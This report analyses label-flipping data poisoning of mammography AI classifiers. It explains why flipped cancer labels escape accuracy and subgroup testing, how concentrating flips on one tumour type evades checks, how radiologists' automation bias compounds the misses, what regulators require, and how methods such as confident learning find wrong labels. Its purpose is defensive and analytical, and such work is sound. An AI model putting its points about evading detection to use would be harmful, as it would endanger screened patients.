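News searches up to late 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning the labels of a medical imaging model. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said he was not suggesting that such attacks were happening in health care.

The closest reports describe other kinds of incident. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* claims that in 2026 an intruder altered chest X-rays on their way to an AI system at an NHS trust in the east of England, so that the system would miss signs of disease. The article names neither the trust nor the system's supplier, and nothing has corroborated it. Even if true, this would be evasion, not poisoning. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports an incident at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York that concerned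 patient privacy, not label accuracy.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that deliberate label-flipping is rare, since hospitals do discover and disclose ransomware attacks and privacy breaches. A criminal who has broken into an archive also has easier ways to make money than spoiling a future classifier. Accidental mislabelling is certain to occur, because every screening programme has interval cancers and some of them were visible on earlier mammograms. If a mammogram classifier in use today learned from cancers labelled as normal, the mislabelling is far more likely to have been accidental than deliberate.

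But we shouldn't conclude that deliberate flipping has never happened, because nobody seems to be counting cases. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, reports that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning occurs. A deliberately flipped label is also hard to recognise, because it looks just like a clerical error or a missed tumour. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months and could take years, though they based these figures on scenarios, not measurements.

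Even if someone found the wrong labels, proving that they were deliberate may be impossible without a reliable record of who changed them. Investigators at Perry had a confession and nearly 1,300 mammograms that no radiologist had read. They would have far less evidence if someone altered a few dozen labels in an archive that already contained hundreds of honest mistakes.

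## Would testing reveal the damage?

Before releasing a classifier, a developer tests it on images not used in training. This test can easily fail to reveal the damage from flipped labels, mainly because cancers are so rare in screening that a classifier can miss many more of them with little effect on the usual performance figures.

### Why accuracy hides missed cancers

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 screening examinations, 60 of them with cancer, and a classifier has a specificity of 90%. At a sensitivity of 85%, it catches 51 of the cancers and misses 9. If flipped training labels lower its sensitivity to 60%, it catches 36 and misses 24, but its accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points, from 89.97% to 89.82%. The standard error of accuracy on a test set of this size is about 0.3 points, so this fall is too small to distinguish from chance.

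Accuracy is the average of the success rates in the two classes, weighted by each class's share of the test cases. If the damage affects only one class, accuracy can fall by no more than that class's share. *Poisoned Acoustics*, the study of vehicle sounds, states this bound and notes that it holds for any classifier. With 60 cancers in 10,000 examinations, missing every cancer would lower accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Accuracy can fall further when cancers are more common. In Zhou and colleagues' mammogram study, 74 of the 438 test images showed cancer, so a 25-point fall in sensitivity would have lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

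Flipping labels in only one class usually affects the classifier's results on both, and may raise its accuracy. Of the 1,045 examinations that the undamaged classifier flags in the example, 994 are false alarms. Flipped labels also lower the scores of harmless findings that look like cancer, so some of these false alarms disappear. If 16 disappeared, the damaged classifier would make one fewer error than the undamaged one despite missing 15 more cancers, so its accuracy would be slightly higher. The AUC is not a reliable substitute for accuracy here, because it can stay the same when the flips are spread evenly over the cancers.

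### Did 48 labels really hide the trucks?

*Poisoned Acoustics* seems to illustrate the bound. A network trained with 48 truck recordings relabelled as cars classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its accuracy stayed at 87.6%. That is a very large effect for so few labels, and the published figures are not fully consistent.

The 48 flipped labels are 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. At that flip rate, a network that memorises its training labels should classify about 26% of new trucks as cars. If car is the only alternative, a network that averages over similar sounds should change its answer only for recordings whose true probability of being a truck is between 0.50 and 0.68. A 95.7% failure rate would require nearly all the trucks to fall within that range.

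The paper doesn't give the number of trucks in the test set, but it was probably 39. One of the reported percentages, 94.87%, is 37 out of 39, and 39 is 15% of the roughly 260 trucks in the collection. If the test set was also 15% of all the recordings, it had about 1,440 recordings. Turning 37 correct answers into errors should then have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85.0%, but the reported accuracy did not fall. The paper gives an expected loss of up to 2.9 points and describes this as less than the variation between training runs, but it does not report that variation.

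Accuracy may have stayed the same because the network was already bad at recognising trucks. The paper reports that the network trained on correct labels classified about 0% of trucks as cars, but not how many it classified correctly. If it mistook most of them for buses, the flipped labels replaced one wrong answer with another. About 84% of the recordings are cars, so a program that always answered "car" would be almost as accurate as the network.

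The results at higher flip rates also raise doubts. Flipping 96 labels, over half the trucks, had no more effect than flipping 48. The largest attack supposedly flipped 192 truck labels, more than the training set contained. The bound on accuracy is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on this experiment, but I would not cite the experiment as evidence that 48 wrong labels can make a network stop recognising a class. To settle the question, we would need to know how many trucks the network recognised before the attack.

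### How many cancers a test needs

Measuring sensitivity avoids the problem with accuracy, but the estimate depends only on the cancers in the test set. With 60 cancers, an estimate of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 94%. Even a test this small would usually reveal a fall to 60% if the developer had an earlier result to compare it with, but it would not usually reveal a fall to 80%.

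Distinguishing a sensitivity of 85% from one of 80% with two independent test sets requires about 900 cancers in each, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six cancers per 1,000 examinations, each set would need 150,000 examinations. Adding known cancers from an archive greatly reduces that number, but any tumours the archive wrongly lists as normal won't be among those added.

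Testing two classifiers on the same images takes fewer cases because each cancer serves as its own comparison. If the damaged classifier misses an extra 5% of the cancers and catches none that the undamaged one missed, about 160 cancers are enough. However, a developer whose labels have been flipped normally has only the damaged classifier. A version trained before the tampering would be a useful comparison, but a new product has no earlier version.

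Without a comparison, a developer might take low sensitivity as a sign of a mediocre classifier. Zhou and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 59.5%, though nobody had tampered with its labels. A developer who got the same result from a poisoned training set could reasonably blame the small number of images or the design of the network.

The threshold can also conceal the damage, because developers often lower it until the classifier reaches a set sensitivity on known cancers. If the flipped labels were concentrated in one type of cancer, the classifier may still reach that sensitivity by flagging many more healthy women or by catching more cancers of other types. Testers can check for both effects by comparing specificity at a fixed sensitivity and counting missed cancers separately for each type.

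### When the losses are all in one tumour type

A classifier can stop recognising one tumour type without a clear drop in its sensitivity to cancers overall, just as it can miss many cancers with little change in overall accuracy. Suppose 6 of the 60 cancers in the test set are of a rare type that the classifier stops recognising. It then catches about 46 cancers instead of 51, and its overall sensitivity falls from 85% to 77%, which is still inside the confidence interval for an undamaged classifier. Accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

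A tester who looked at those six cancers separately would notice at once that the classifier had missed them all. A classifier that catches 85% of cancers would miss all six by chance only about once in 88,000 tests. A partial loss is harder to detect. If sensitivity for the rare type fell to 60%, the classifier would miss three or more of the six only 46% of the time, compared with about 5% for an undamaged classifier.

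Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) showed in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that good averages can hide failures of this kind. "Hidden stratification" means that a class such as "cancer" contains distinct groups of cases that nobody has labelled separately. They tested a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures. It caught only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures, which were too few to lower the overall figure much.

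In their more worrying chest X-ray example, a network trained on the large NIH collection had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist who examined its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without one, who still needed treatment. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected how well the network recognised treated patients.

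Neither of these networks was trained on deliberately flipped labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a set of bone X-rays that comes closer, because its accidental labelling errors were concentrated in one condition. When a radiologist found degenerative joint disease, the original label was "abnormal" in only 60% of cases, compared with 92% for fractures, so about 40% of the joint disease cases had flipped labels. The network's AUC was 0.76 for joint disease and 0.91 overall. The wrong labels may have contributed to this gap, but degenerative disease is also harder to see, and the study didn't retrain the network on corrected labels to separate the two causes.

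Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden groups. Specialists can list the important types in advance and label the test images accordingly, but they may leave one out. A radiologist can look for patterns among the classifier's mistakes, as happened with the chest drains, but may overlook a rare type. Software can group images that the network represents similarly into clusters and compare the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the bone X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known types.

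According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard check still divides test images by recorded categories, so it cannot find a group that nobody has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically relevant failures don't always follow the categories most readily available to developers. For a mammogram classifier, the standard check gives some protection against an attacker who chooses targets from pathology reports, because a tester can use the same reports to check each tumour type. An attacker who chooses tumours by their appearance leaves no such category to check, and neither does a radiologist who keeps overlooking the same faint sign.

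### Test sets with the same wrong labels

All these checks assume that the test labels are correct. Developers often divide one archive into training and test images, so whatever corrupted the training labels has probably corrupted the test labels too. How much this matters depends on which cancers were labelled as normal.

If the flips fall at random on cancers in the test set, the measured sensitivity is still right on average, because the cancers that kept their labels are a random sample of all the cancers. It is just based on fewer cancers.

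Targeted flips differ because they remove the affected type from the cancers counted in the test. Suppose 12 of the 60 test cancers are of one type and all 12 are labelled "non-cancer". Suppose also that one classifier was trained on correct labels and another learned to classify this type as normal.

| | Trained on correct labels | Trained on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, using the true test labels | 51 of 60 (85%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |
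| Cancers caught, using the flipped test labels | 41 of 48 (85%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| False alarms, using the true test labels | 994 | 994 |
| False alarms, using the flipped test labels | 1,004 | 994 |

With the flipped test labels, both classifiers seem to have the same sensitivity. The undamaged one looks slightly worse because ten of the cancers it caught are scored as false alarms, so a developer choosing between the two on these results would pick the damaged one.

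Ordinary benchmarks also contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. Software flagged suspicious labels, and online workers checked all of them, except in the two largest collections, where they checked a sample. The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average. From this, the team estimated that at least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong.

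The team then compared 34 image-recognition networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking. But on the mislabelled photographs, the networks that agreed most with the original labels generally scored worst against the corrected labels. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may have learned the systematic mistakes in the labels.

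This reversal may be partly an artefact of how the team found the errors. The software that flagged the photographs used predictions from the network ResNet-50, so it tended to pick cases where that network disagreed with the original label. ResNet-50 and its smaller relative ResNet-18 would therefore do badly on the original labels of those photographs and well on the corrected ones. The evidence that test labels contain many errors is stronger than the evidence that larger networks are more likely to copy them.

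Northcutt and colleagues recommend spending more of the labelling budget on the test set, even if this makes the training labels less reliable. NYU did roughly this with its mammograms when it cleaned only the test set. Removing a doubtful case stops an overlooked tumour from counting as normal, but it doesn't add that tumour to the cancers used to measure sensitivity. A test set with very clean labels can therefore still be a poor test of how well a classifier detects the faint tumours that radiologists tend to miss. To measure that, a developer would need follow-up records and a second look at the earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer.

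Because cancers are rare, mislabelling a few healthy women as having cancer can also distort measured sensitivity. If 30 healthy women in the set of 10,000 carried the label "cancer", the sound classifier would appear to catch 54 of 90 cancers, or 60%. A tester therefore needs to check whether the apparently missed cases are really cancers before blaming the training data for a poor result.

### What regulators ask for

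The main American document on these tests is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. The FDA issued this guidance as a draft in January 2025, and even a final version would not be binding. It still appears to be a draft. In July 2026, the FDA's website marked it "not for implementation", and the agency had put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for the 2026 fiscal year. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency's device centre still planned to finish it, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

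The draft names data poisoning as a cybersecurity risk and gives medical diagnosis as an example of what it could affect. It suggests that developers validate and clean their data, look for anomalies, and use integrity checks such as cryptographic hashes. A hash of the images alone would miss flipped labels, but one that also covers the labels would reveal any later change. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes a scheme of this kind. Hashing can't detect labels that were already wrong when the hash was calculated, such as the false entries made by the technician at Perry Hospital.

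The draft also suggests adversarial training against poisoning. This usually means training a network on altered images with their original labels, which protects mainly against evasion. It does not correct the label on a tumour marked "non-cancer". The draft also lists two security tests as a minimum. Testers feed the software malformed input to see whether it fails, and they try to break into the system. The break-in test might expose a way to reach the labels, but neither test would show that someone had already changed them.

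European law is more direct. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 10 requires datasets to be as free of errors as possible, which also covers honest mistakes. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not set a minimum number of cancers or require a check for each tumour type, so detecting a targeted flip would depend on the technical standards and on how closely assessors examine the labels.

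The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security in May 2025. It advises developers to record where their data came from, use hashes and digital signatures, and control who can change the data. These measures would make it harder for an intruder to flip labels unnoticed, and a record of signed changes could help investigators trace an insider. But an authorised person can still sign a wrong label, deliberately or by mistake. The guidance is voluntary and includes no test of whether the finished classifier misses cancers.

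### Before and after approval

The FDA draft's advice on ordinary testing is more likely to catch a damaged classifier than its advice on poisoning. The FDA asks developers to explain how they established the true diagnosis for each case and how they would deal with wrong annotations. It recommends that annotators work independently and that developers keep the test data away from the training process. The test data should generally come from different sites, and the draft suggests at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

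Testing at separate sites is a strong defence against an attacker at one hospital, who would have to corrupt the test labels elsewhere as well. If those labels are right and there are enough cancers, a large loss in cancer detection should show up as low sensitivity. A small loss could still go unnoticed if the classifier meets the performance goal that the developer set in advance. Separate sites offer less protection against honest mistakes, because hospitals that all treat the absence of a biopsy as proof of health will mislabel the same kinds of tumour.

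The draft also calls for results by subgroup, including disease variables, age, race and type of equipment. A targeted flip therefore has a reasonable chance of being noticed if it follows one of these categories. But unless the developer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the draft calls only for "reasonable numbers", which need not be large enough for a statistically reliable result. A test with six cancers of a rare type could therefore be acceptable, and it would reveal a complete failure to detect that type but probably not a partial one.

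For software that assists a radiologist, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares radiologists' performance with and without the software. If the radiologists find the tumours that the classifier misses, the combined result may hide the damage. The draft says that both a reader study and a separate test of the classifier may be needed in some cases, and the separate test is more useful for detecting flipped labels.

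Routine monitoring after approval mostly looks for changes in performance, such as those caused by new equipment or a different patient population. A classifier trained on flipped labels performs badly from its first day in use, so there is no decline to detect. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan under the 510(k) route, where a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but someone would first have to connect a missed cancer with the software.

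An update to an existing classifier is easier to check, because the hospital can compare results before and after it. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 60%, the classifier would catch 36 cancers per 10,000 examinations instead of 51. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 30,000 examinations before the update and 30,000 after it. The share of examinations the classifier flags can give a much earlier warning. If one-sided flipping lowered scores generally and flags fell from 1,045 to 900 per 10,000 examinations, the change would be clear without waiting for any diagnoses. If the flips affected only the rare tumour type, flags would fall by only about five per 10,000.

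## What would a damaged classifier mean for patients?

A radiologist may still spot a tumour that a classifier has labelled as normal. The harm to patients therefore depends on how many people also check the image and whether the software's output influences them. No study has followed patients whose mammograms were classified by a label-poisoned model, so any estimate of harm has to combine trials of undamaged classifiers with experiments on how radiologists react to wrong advice.

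### The jobs clinics give to AI

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. Software can replace one of the two radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated this with Google's system on mammograms from five screening services in the British National Health Service (NHS). In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. The team then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patient care, and had to reset its decision threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones.

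A more cautious arrangement keeps both human readers and adds the software as an extra check. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), neither reader could see the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman the software had flagged, senior readers reviewed her images with the suspicious areas marked.

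Software can also mark suspicious areas while the radiologist first reads the image. In triage, it sorts examinations by risk, so that one person reads the low-risk ones and two people read the rest. Some researchers have let the software rule out low-risk examinations, which nobody then reads.

### The MASAI trial and later studies

The best evidence on any of these uses comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which used AI both to triage mammograms and to mark suspicious areas. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity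 comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with cancer counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
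| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) also reports that the AI-supported group needed 44% less reading. The reported 12% fall in interval cancers with AI may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial did establish that AI support was not worse than ordinary double reading by more than its preset margin of 20%.

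Other countries are testing or already using similar systems. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) evaluated AI in everyday use in the German programme. In Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her team tested using AI to rule out low-risk examinations, and radiologists read only about a third of the total, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The abstract published by the Institut national du cancer (2026) reports that workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the study's non-inferiority standard.

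In November 2026, the NHS began inviting women to join EDITH, a trial that should include nearly 700,000 of them over three years. It will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. A specialist will still look at every scan. The trial can use four AI systems, so a corrupt training set behind one of them would not necessarily affect every woman, and its results could be compared with those of the other three.

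### What happens to 120 missed cancers

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, 600 of them have cancer, and flipped training labels lower the classifier's sensitivity from 85% to 65%. The classifier would then flag 390 of the cancers instead of 510, missing 120 more.

The starting figure of 85% is an assumption, though a reasonable one. In an American study reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), an AI system had a sensitivity of 74.4% when only its "elevated risk" category counted as positive and 94.0% when "intermediate risk" counted too. Radiologists reached 88.6%.

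The number of these 120 women who leave with a false all-clear depends on four further assumptions:

- Before the damage, the clinic diagnosed every one of the 120 cancers, because the software flagged them and someone acted on the flag.
- A radiologist whom the software does not influence catches 70% of them.
- A radiologist who is swayed by the absence of a mark catches 40%. Both percentages are rounded from an experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*.
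- Where two people read an image, their mistakes are independent, and the clinic recalls the woman if either of them sees the tumour.

| Use of the classifier | People who read each of the 120 cancers | Extra cancers missed if readers are not swayed | Extra cancers missed if readers are swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after two readers who cannot see its result | 2 | 11 | Does not apply |
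| Replaces one of two readers, and the other cannot see its result | 1 | 36 | Does not apply |
| Shows marks to both readers | 2 | 11 | 43 |
| Triage to a single reader, with marks | 1 | 36 | 72 |
| Rules out examinations | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The first assumption overstates the harm, since panels overrule some correct flags even when the software works well. The independence assumption understates it, because two radiologists tend to overlook the same faint tumours. The figures are useful for comparing the rows, but they are not a forecast.

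A damaged classifier used as an extra check leaves women no worse off than they would have been without AI, because two people still read every image without seeing its output. Triage with marks is riskier because a cancer that gets a low score is read by only one person, and the missing mark may mislead that reader. MASAI's gain in sensitivity, 6.7 percentage points, would mean detecting about 40 more of these 600 cancers. The extra misses under triage would cancel most of that gain in the better case and exceed it in the worse one.

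In the last row, the worst case, the software rules out all 120 examinations. A clinic would normally set the threshold for ruling out an examination well below the threshold for raising an alarm, so some of the 120 would probably score high enough to be read by a human. If half did, 60 cancers would go unread. A low rule-out threshold protects well against label flips spread evenly over all cancers, but much less against flips concentrated on one tumour type.

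### Do radiologists catch what the software misses?

The table's last column matters because people tend to follow automated advice, a habit known as automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists using a pretend AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists first read ten mammograms for which the system always suggested the correct BI-RADS category, then 40 more, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion.

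The very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of the mammograms when the advice was right, but for only 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists.

These falls are very large, but they don't measure missed cancers, because a wrong BI-RADS category is often a small error and some of the wrong suggestions were too high, which would cause false alarms instead. Dratsch and colleagues also had no readings without AI for comparison, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder to read.

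Taib and colleagues avoided both problems. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system's mistakes were real and included 14 cancers it had failed to mark. The readers caught a median of 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

This is very close to what a radiologist would experience with a damaged classifier, which would leave a tumour unmarked. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on fewer points per second in these cases, which may explain the misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also took longer over images with many marks, a median of 34 seconds with four or more compared with 25 seconds with none. False alarms did not mislead them in the same way, and their specificity rose from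 21% to 39% on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and 14 missed cancers. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI, and the study used only one company's software. More practice might make readers warier of AI, but Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna expects it to make them more trusting. In an editorial that Hall quotes, she warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system could overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

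A third experiment found a smaller but similar effect. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw the recommendation before deciding followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced readers and 30.0% for the most experienced. Giving an opinion first hardly helped, as radiologists still changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases.

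Both rates fell to about 17% with heatmaps that showed which parts of the image had influenced the network. This benefit may not carry over to label flipping. The Milan team altered the recommendations but not the network, so a heatmap could still highlight a tumour when the recommendation understated the suspicion of cancer. If a network has learned from flipped labels that such tumours are normal, its heatmap may not highlight them either.

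All three experiments contained far more errors than a clinic would see. If specificity is 90% in the example of 100,000 women, the damaged classifier passes 89,670 examinations as normal. Of these, 210 show cancer, or about one in 430, compared with one in 1,000 before the damage. A radiologist could read unflagged mammograms for days without seeing a tumour, and would have little chance to learn that the software had become unreliable. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes rarer. The 40% in the table could therefore be too optimistic.

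In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 mammograms more accurately with AI support, on average. They also spent more time on the areas the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is efficient when the marks are right, but any tumour the AI misses is in the area that radiologists spend less time on.

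### When all the misses are of one type

If the 120 extra misses are scattered at random among the 600 cancers, every woman with cancer has a 35% chance of being missed by the software, up from 15%. If they all fall on one type that accounts for 160 of the cancers, the software flags only 16 of that type, down from 136. Women with that type then have a 90% chance of being missed, while the chance for women with other cancers stays at 15%.

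The concentrated misses do more harm over time because screening relies on repetition. A tumour missed at one visit usually gets another chance to be found at the next. The software misses 210 of the 600 cancers at each visit, whether its errors are scattered or concentrated. Under the unrealistic assumptions that no tumour grows or causes symptoms between visits and that the two results are independent within each group, it misses about 74 cancers at both visits if the errors are scattered and about 140 if they are concentrated. Tumours do grow and become easier to see, but growth may not help much if the network has learned to ignore the affected type of cancer altogether.

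Human readers could also be a weaker safeguard if the mislabelled tumours were the faint ones that radiologists had overlooked, because the software and the person checking it would then tend to miss the same kind of tumour. If many clinics buy the same product, women at all of them face the same error, so a second opinion at another hospital might not help.

The harm from a delayed diagnosis depends on the tumour. Women with interval cancers, which are found between screenings, have higher death rates and more often need invasive treatment than women whose cancers are found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Part of this difference arises because fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear between screenings, so the difference overstates the harm of missing an average tumour. A classifier that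 consistently missed a fast-growing type would do much more harm than one that consistently missed a slow-growing type.

### How long the pattern could go unnoticed

The damage would show up as cancers diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening, but counting these interval cancers takes years. A programme that screens every two years can't finish the count until two years after the last screening it covers, and in England, which screens every three years, the wait is a year longer. The MASAI trial screened its last women in December 2022 and didn't publish its interval cancers until January 2026, even though counting them was its main purpose.

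The number of interval cancers may also fail to reveal the damage. If half of the women behind the 36 extra misses from triage to a single unswayed reader develop symptoms before their next screening, there would be 18 more interval cancers. At MASAI's rate, 100,000 women would have about 155 anyway, and chance typically moves that number by about 12 in either direction, so the increase would be easy to dismiss. The true share may even be lower than half. In MASAI, AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. This suggests (very roughly, given the wide confidence interval) that many cancers missed at one screening aren't found until the next.

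Misses concentrated in one type of cancer would be easier to find, provided someone counted interval cancers by type. If the affected type made up the same share of interval cancers as of all cancers, the clinic would expect about 41 interval cancers of that type, typically give or take about six by chance, and would see 59. But a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would need five years of screening to reach those numbers, plus the two-year wait.

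Radiology has been slow to notice disappointing software before. American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, an older technology that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and insurers paid for it. As Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit everyone had assumed, but those studies came only years later.

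## Can wrong labels be found before training?

A developer can find many wrong labels before training, but the most harmful ones are often the hardest to find. A wrong label is easiest to spot when it contradicts another record about the same woman or the labels on similar images. If a faint tumour was never diagnosed, labelling it as normal may contradict neither. A wrong label on an obvious tumour may also be hard to spot if most similar tumours are mislabelled the same way.

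### Other records about the same women

The simplest check for a hospital that derived its labels from pathology reports is to apply the same rule to the original reports again and compare the results with the training file. This requires no radiologist or statistical method. Any cancer that someone relabelled in the file shows up as a difference. The check fails if the attacker changed the report itself, or if the report never included the diagnosis.

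A log of who changed each label helps in a similar way, and honest changes from "cancer" to "non-cancer" should be rare enough for someone to check them all. But the log must also record new images, since an attacker can add mislabelled tumours instead of changing existing labels. Like a hash, it doesn't help with a label that was wrong when it was first entered.

Later records can reveal cancers that the 120-day rule used by Park and colleagues missed. Their mammograms date from 2010 to 2022, so the hospital's files may cover another ten years for a woman screened early in that period. By the rough estimate given earlier, interval cancers followed a few hundred of the examinations in their first training set. A radiologist who re-read only those mammograms would find a wrong label on at least one in five.

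Cancers found at the next screening or recorded in a registry would add cases to the list. The method doesn't work for recent mammograms because they have no later records yet.

### Second readings

If no record contradicts a label, someone has to look at the image again. Radiologists did this for about 30,000 chest X-rays from the NIH collection. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues compared the new labels with the old ones on 26,684 of these images in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2022). Of the 6,669 X-rays labelled "no finding", 556 (8.3%) had opacities of the kind that pneumonia causes. The radiologists found such opacities in 6,012 X-rays altogether, and the original labels of 1,657 of them (28%) didn't mention pneumonia or anything closely related to it, even though no attacker had changed them.

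The NIH collection has 112,000 images, so even this large effort covered only about a quarter of them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls large-scale manual relabelling impractical and notes that collections labelled entirely by experts often contain fewer than 1,000 images. Most developers therefore need a way to choose which images to read again.

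Suppose an archive has 20,000 examinations labelled normal, 100 of which show cancer, and a detector of wrong labels has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The detector flags 80 of the 100 cancers and 995 of the 19,900 examinations that really are normal, for a total of 1,075. A radiologist who reads the flagged examinations will find a wrong label in about one of every 13, compared with one in 200 when reading the whole archive. The other 20 cancers stay in the training set labelled as normal.

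Nearly all of the 1,075 images the radiologist has to read are false flags. Raising the specificity to 99% would reduce the number to 279, whereas raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase it by 20, to 1,095.

A developer could save the radiologist's time by deleting all 1,075 examinations unread. This would remove only 995 of the 19,900 normal examinations, but probably the ones with harmless findings that look most like cancer. A classifier needs these to learn not to raise false alarms. Deletion would also remove 80 cancers that the radiologist would have relabelled correctly on a second reading.

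### Confident learning

The best-known statistical detector is confident learning, the method behind the survey of ten benchmark test sets described earlier. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, first get a prediction for each image from a network that did not train on it. They split the data into four parts, train on three, score the images in the fourth, and repeat until every image has a score. These out-of-sample predictions are necessary because a network that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label.

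The next step sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average score for that class among images labelled as that class. Suppose mammograms labelled "cancer" have an average cancer score of 0.6, and those labelled "non-cancer" have an average non-cancer score of 0.97. A mammogram labelled "non-cancer" with a cancer score of 0.7 has a non-cancer score of 0.3. It clears only the cancer threshold, so the method counts it as a suspected cancer. If its cancer score were 0.5, it would clear neither threshold and the method would not count it. If an image clears both, the method picks the class with the higher score.

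The counts form a table with the given labels down the side and the suspected true labels across the top. For mammograms it has four cells, and the important one contains images labelled "non-cancer" that are probably cancers. The developer can scale each row to the number of images with that label to estimate how many labels are wrong in each direction. The developer can then send the images in the error cells to a radiologist, largest contradictions first, or delete them.

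A separate threshold for each class helps because one-sided flipping lowers the scores of all cancers. If every cancer were unmistakable and 60% of them had been labelled normal, an ideal network would give each one a cancer score of 0.4. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would find none of the errors. Confident learning would find them all, because its threshold for the cancer class would also fall to 0.4.

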